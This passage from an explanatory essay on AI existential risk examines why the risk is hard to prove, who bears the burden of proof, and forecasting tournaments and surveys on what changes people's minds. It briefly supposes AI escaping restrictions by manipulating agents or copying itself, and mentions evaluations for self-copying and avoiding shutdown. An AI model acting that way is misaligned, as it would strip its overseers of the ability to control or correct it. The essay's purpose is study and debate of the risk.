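- The AI has to be able to take apart almost anything in its environment.
- Some outcomes have to represent human extinction.
- The AI has to have some way round its restrictions, such as manipulating other agents, copying itself, breaking the restrictions physically, or doing something its designers had not foreseen.

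The model would also have to be a serious attempt to describe the real world. Finally, for a rigorous proof, experts would have to be able to work out the best strategy for each goal and show that it was the best.

These requirements conflict, because each feature that makes a model informative also makes it harder to analyse. The real world has everything on the list but is far too complicated for anyone to work out the best strategy. Simple games are easy to solve, but they leave out most of what matters. Any model good enough to test the claim may be too complex for exact results, so present scientific methods might be unable to detect the danger even if it is real.

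This explains well why neither side has a proof, but scientific work could still inform the question. Nobody can solve the equations for the whole climate exactly, yet climate models are informative. Kovarik and colleagues accept that a model too complex to solve could still be useful for experiments, and that researchers might split the problem into smaller parts and study each one. Their hypothesis is also about unlimited optimisation, which real AI may never achieve. They suspect, but do not prove, that every adequate model would be too complex.

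Their paper implies that a real danger might be impossible to prove formally, and an imaginary one impossible to disprove. A sceptic who demands a formal proof may therefore be asking for something nobody could provide, and someone who warns of extinction cannot treat the lack of a disproof as support.

### Who bears the burden of proof

Sceptics often say that anyone who makes an extraordinary claim has to prove it. People worried about AI reply that anyone who builds a potentially deadly machine has to prove it is safe. Neither side can prove its case, so applying either rule literally decides the dispute in advance.

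It helps to separate what people should believe from what they should do. How bad a disaster would be has no bearing on how likely it is, so high stakes are no reason to believe in a danger. But they are a reason to take precautions against a danger that is fairly unlikely. A precaution is worth its cost, on average, if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance of disaster, *r* is the share of that risk the precaution removes, *L* is the loss and *C* is the cost. With a one in 2,000 chance of a disaster that would kill eight billion people, a precaution that removed a tenth of the risk would save 400,000 lives on average, before counting future generations. That would justify a great deal of research and testing. It might not justify a long ban on AI, which could delay medical advances that would have saved more people. A ban that moved the work to less careful countries might also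 remove no risk at all.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares warnings about AI with those of the engineers who tried to stop the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. The engineers had no large statistical trials, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch, and refusing to act on rough judgements would also have been a decision.

One objection is that this reasoning lets anyone demand anything by inventing a big enough disaster. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger threatens an unimaginably large harm unless the victim hands over some money. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Ord and colleagues address more fanciful cases, such as the possibility that dropping a pencil would destroy the world. Nobody can completely rule this out, but there is no reason to think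 that dropping the pencil is more dangerous than holding on to it, so the two possibilities cancel out. A warning therefore needs a plausible mechanism that makes one choice riskier than another. Misaligned AI has such a mechanism, but the accidental release of grey goo hardly does, since someone would have to add the dangerous abilities on purpose.

Once someone has described a plausible mechanism for harm, the people who want to build the technology should do most of the checking. They have the best access to the evidence, they expect to profit, and they are imposing a risk on people who never agreed to it. Similarly, the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria say nobody should create them unless strong evidence emerges that the bacteria would not be exceptionally dangerous.

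But builders should not be the only judges. Ord and colleagues warn that people tend to reach the answer they want, so a project's supporters find it safe and its opponents find it dangerous. They recommend that independent groups repeat the calculations, and that one team assess the risk while another tries to show that it is real. AI companies make independent checks harder when they keep their evidence secret, as Anthropic did with much of what METR found most informative, even if they have a good reason.

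People who warn of a catastrophe still have to support their claim, and they need a stronger case when they ask for more. A plausible mechanism was enough to justify having a few physicists check whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Someone who wants every country to stop developing AI has to show that the danger is substantial, that stopping would reduce it, and that a less drastic precaution would not do nearly as well.

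## What has changed people's minds about these risks

An argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them, and persuasive if it changes people's minds. A vivid story about diamondoid bacteria may persuade readers without supporting any of its steps, and even a correct calculation may persuade nobody. Since 2022, several groups of researchers have measured what persuades people about AI. Their studies hardly cover nanotechnology, though one used Joy's essay.

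### Four months of paid argument

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Of the 169 participants, 80 were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about events up to two years away. The other 89 were experts in fields such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. Their median forecasts were far apart:

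| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

"Catastrophe" meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity, and "extinction" meant that no more than 5,000 people survived. The last row includes only the AI experts.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants in the study changed their minds, even though they argued in teams, wrote down their reasons, and could earn money by persuading others. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that people look for evidence that supports what they already believe, especially when nobody will find out for decades whether they were wrong. They point out that the people most worried about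 AI made extreme forecasts only about the distant future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. But someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only when it is more capable than people would also predict little harm soon and great harm later.

Participants gave more ordinary explanations. One thought slow comment threads were a poor way to discuss such complicated subjects. Another often waited more than a week for a reply and had forgotten the details by then. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. So the four months included less real debate than their length suggests.

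The size of the gap may also depend on who signed up. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The wording of the questions may matter even more. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people answered in percentages and one in 15 million when they answered in odds. An employee of the Institute expected the wording to sway the tournament's participants less, but had no measurement to support this.

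### How the short-term forecasts turned out

Thirty-eight of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares these answers with the forecasts and finds that both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress. Across three tests of language models and the International Mathematical Olympiad, the experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and the superforecasters gave 9.7%. The superforecasters gave only a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by 2025, which it did.

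These results count against anyone whose main reason for calm was that AI would progress slowly. They are weaker evidence about extinction. All four reflect the same surprise, that language models improved quickly, so they are closer to one test than to four. They also concern AI's capabilities rather than its goals. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from about 0.2% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%, so a large gap remained.

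Over all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended past trends. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and hydrogen, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. A person's accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their estimate of long-term risk, so it is little help in deciding whose estimate to trust.

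### The search for a shared crux

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a project called *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and other effective altruists had suggested the worried experts. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried expert spent 31.

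The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics had little to do with even that small drop. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because AI had begun to get attention from policymakers and the public. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain why they still disagreed.

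The participants looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates of the long-term risk. Good cruxes are rare, partly because a consistent forecaster's estimate today is already the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely each answer is.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anna thinks AI is 80% likely to show some dangerous ability by 2030. She would put the risk of disaster at 30% if it did and 5% if it did not, so her estimate today is 25%. Ben thinks the ability is 20% likely to appear, and he would put the risk at 3% if it did and 0.5% if it did not, so his estimate today is 1%. The gap between them is 24 points. It would grow to 27 if the ability appeared and shrink to 4.5 if it did not. But if Anna and Ben agreed about how likely the ability was, and Anna would remain the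 more worried either way, learning whether it appeared would, on average, leave them as far apart as before.

A question can be expected to narrow a gap like this only if the two sides predict different answers. In the earlier tournament, the people most and least worried about AI had largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators. The best shared crux in the new study was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 points to about 21.5.

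The two groups agreed more about the distant future. Much of their disagreement about AI's dangers was therefore about timing. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100. The worried group put the chance of a set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. These outcomes included extinction, a halving of the population and very low human well-being. But the median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

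The study also widened the gap by counting only extinction and an almost endless collapse of civilisation as existential catastrophes. Someone who expected AI to take permanent control of a large and comfortable human population could give existential catastrophe a tiny probability and still accept Carlsmith's conclusion.

Finally, the groups reasoned from different starting points. The sceptics began with how slowly the world usually changes, and the worried group with the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. The sceptics also distrusted long theoretical arguments and wanted demonstrations. Neither approach is foolish, and debating any single premise would not change either one.

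### What readers and listeners found convincing

*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) gives each argument in a few lines, with brief objections. One argument is that AI is like a second species that will dominate humans as humans dominate other animals. Others are that AI speeds up events until people can no longer steer them, or that it makes catastrophic weapons easier to develop. Grace and Young note that the arguments often rely on the same scenarios and evidence, so a reader who finds all ten plausible does not have ten independent reasons to worry.

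AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports a "small and scrappy poll" that tested the arguments on about 570 members of the American public. When objections appeared beside the arguments, people lowered their estimates of the risk more often than they raised them. Without the objections, they were slightly more likely to raise them, by an average of 1.3%. Whether people answered with a text box, a slider or buttons affected both their first estimate and how much it changed, so an effect this small could easily come from the answer format rather than the argument.

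In 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns asked 28 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences to rate eight introductions to AI safety for how much they liked them, agreed with them and learned from them. The researchers rated a series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt, himself a machine-learning researcher, highest. They rated a talk by Carlsmith on power-seeking AI lowest, although it presents one of the most careful arguments for the risk. They complained about philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear, and asked for evidence from experiments.

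A commenter on the study noticed that little of Steinhardt's posts is about the danger. Their main point is the less controversial claim that AI systems can change in kind as they grow. An article that never mentioned the risk could have received the highest ratings. The ratings help someone who wants engineers to respond well to an article, but they don't show which article would change an engineer's mind about extinction.

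Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience in AI. Their answers fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool that people could always switch off, and thought talk of catastrophe was exaggerated. Others saw future AI as an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. Both views were common, but 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

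Many respondents were unfamiliar with the main ideas of AI safety. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and 21% knew it fairly well or better. Those who knew the term were less likely to think the risks were overstated. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

That may be true of some people, but the evidence is thin. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. Causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. And 51% of respondents thought that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, so many of them accepted something close to instrumental convergence without knowing its name. Sceptics could make the opposite accusation,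 since the most worried respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

Field also gave each person one of four short readings: an extract from Joy's essay, a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, a dramatic forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a news story that did not mention extinction. Russell's piece got the best reception, but none of the readings clearly changed people's beliefs. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, so it could have missed a modest effect.

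A public talk had more effect. In March 2026 Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised objections, and the audience also asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares how likely 89 people thought it was, before and after the event, that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

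| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The average answer rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but people chose from broad bands, which can exaggerate a change in the median. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who also co-wrote the study. Nobody checked whether the new opinions lasted.

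Newcomers changed their minds the most, and the results fit two explanations. Experts may have already taken the arguments into account, or newcomers may have been less able to spot a weak step in them.

### Nielsen's persuasion paradoxes

Nielsen, who had earlier tried to put reasonable limits on a chain of forecasts, thinks the subject itself makes persuasion difficult. *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (Nielsen, 2023) describes three paradoxes.

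The most convincing account of a catastrophe could help someone cause it. Working instructions for a cheap antimatter bomb would prove that such a bomb is possible, but would also help readers build one. People who warn of extinction therefore have a good reason to stay vague, and critics then dismiss them for it. The tournament's organisers faced this problem too. Their funders were worried about spreading dangerous information, so the organisers kept a question about engineered pathogens out of the main debate and asked it in a separate survey.

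Someone who warns of a catastrophe can be excused for not publishing instructions for causing it, but their silence is not evidence that they have any. Someone with no workable plan would look the same from outside. Most of the argument does not depend on such instructions. Researchers can show that training produces the wrong goals, or that monitors miss an attack, without publishing a weapon design. Similarly, scientists published a detailed warning about mirror bacteria before anyone could make them.

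A strong enough warning tends to prevent the disaster it predicts. If physicists had shown in 1940 that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, governments would probably not have built one. The forecasters who became less worried because politicians were paying attention were responding to a similar effect. Nielsen dislikes asking for a single "probability of doom" because it can make the outcome seem independent of what people choose to do. But the absence of a disaster does not show that the warning was right, since the disaster might not have happened anyway.

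The last paradox is that any route to extinction that people can describe in full does not require superhuman intelligence, while the vaguer the description, the more it resembles an appeal to magic. Nielsen suggests getting round this by imagining that we ask an all-knowing oracle whether there is a cheap, simple recipe that would let a bright teenager destroy the world. That question is about physics and existing technology, so people can discuss it without supposing that AI has godlike powers. Whether an AI could find the recipe is a separate question. Nielsen finds that people's intuitions about the oracle's answer differ widely and seem to influence how they think about AI. The prospect of a more intelligent inventor is unlikely to worry someone who doubts that such a recipe exists.

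These obstacles would exist whether or not the danger was real. Nielsen thinks they lead people to fall back on "vibe and tribe", and the search for cruxes gives this some support. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Following peers could be conformity, but it could also be sensible, because trusted colleagues usually change their minds for a reason.

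### When agreement is evidence

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, attributes the disagreement less to money or fame than to people's different thresholds for accepting an argument built on simplified models. Early in the twentieth century, the scientists Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström disagreed about whether carbon dioxide could warm the climate because they trusted different simple models. Better models and decades of measurement eventually settled the question, which more debate might never have done.

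Truong and colleagues sort the premises in disputes about AI into definitions, facts, causes and moral judgements. The studies of persuasion found disagreements of several of these kinds, and each needs a different remedy. Agreeing on what counts as a catastrophe would immediately narrow the gap between forecasters. Measuring what AI can do would help resolve disagreements about facts. Neither would settle how much weight to give a theory about machines that do not exist yet.

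Grace and Young include expert opinion among their ten arguments, since the median estimates from several expert groups put the chance of AI causing extinction or something similar at 0.4% to 5%. They also give the main objection, that none of these groups has shown skill at forecasting speculative events more than five years ahead. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, took part in AI Impacts' survey of experts and later regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complains that its questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen. Grace replies that it is still worth knowing whether most researchers are concerned.

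In the survey behind RAi UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3% of researchers were most worried about existential risk, and it was not among the top ten concerns. This does not contradict the earlier survey, which asked a different question, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about harm that seems certain.

Agreement supports a claim only if people would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. In terms of odds:

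odds after = odds before × P(agree | true) / P(agree | false)

Suppose a sound talk would persuade 60% of newcomers, and an equally polished talk with a false step in its argument would persuade 55%. Learning that one newcomer was persuaded then multiplies the odds that the step is true by about 1.09, which raises a probability of 50% to 52%. A hundred converts from the same audience would add little more, because they all heard the same speaker and could all have missed the same mistake.

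Researchers could test directly whether agreement depends on an argument being sound by giving one audience a sound argument and a similar audience the same argument with an error planted in one step. If both audiences changed their minds equally, their agreement would not be evidence for that step. None of these studies ran this test. Agreement is stronger evidence when the people who agree have checked the step in a way that could have proved them wrong, as experiments did for parts of the warning about mirror bacteria.
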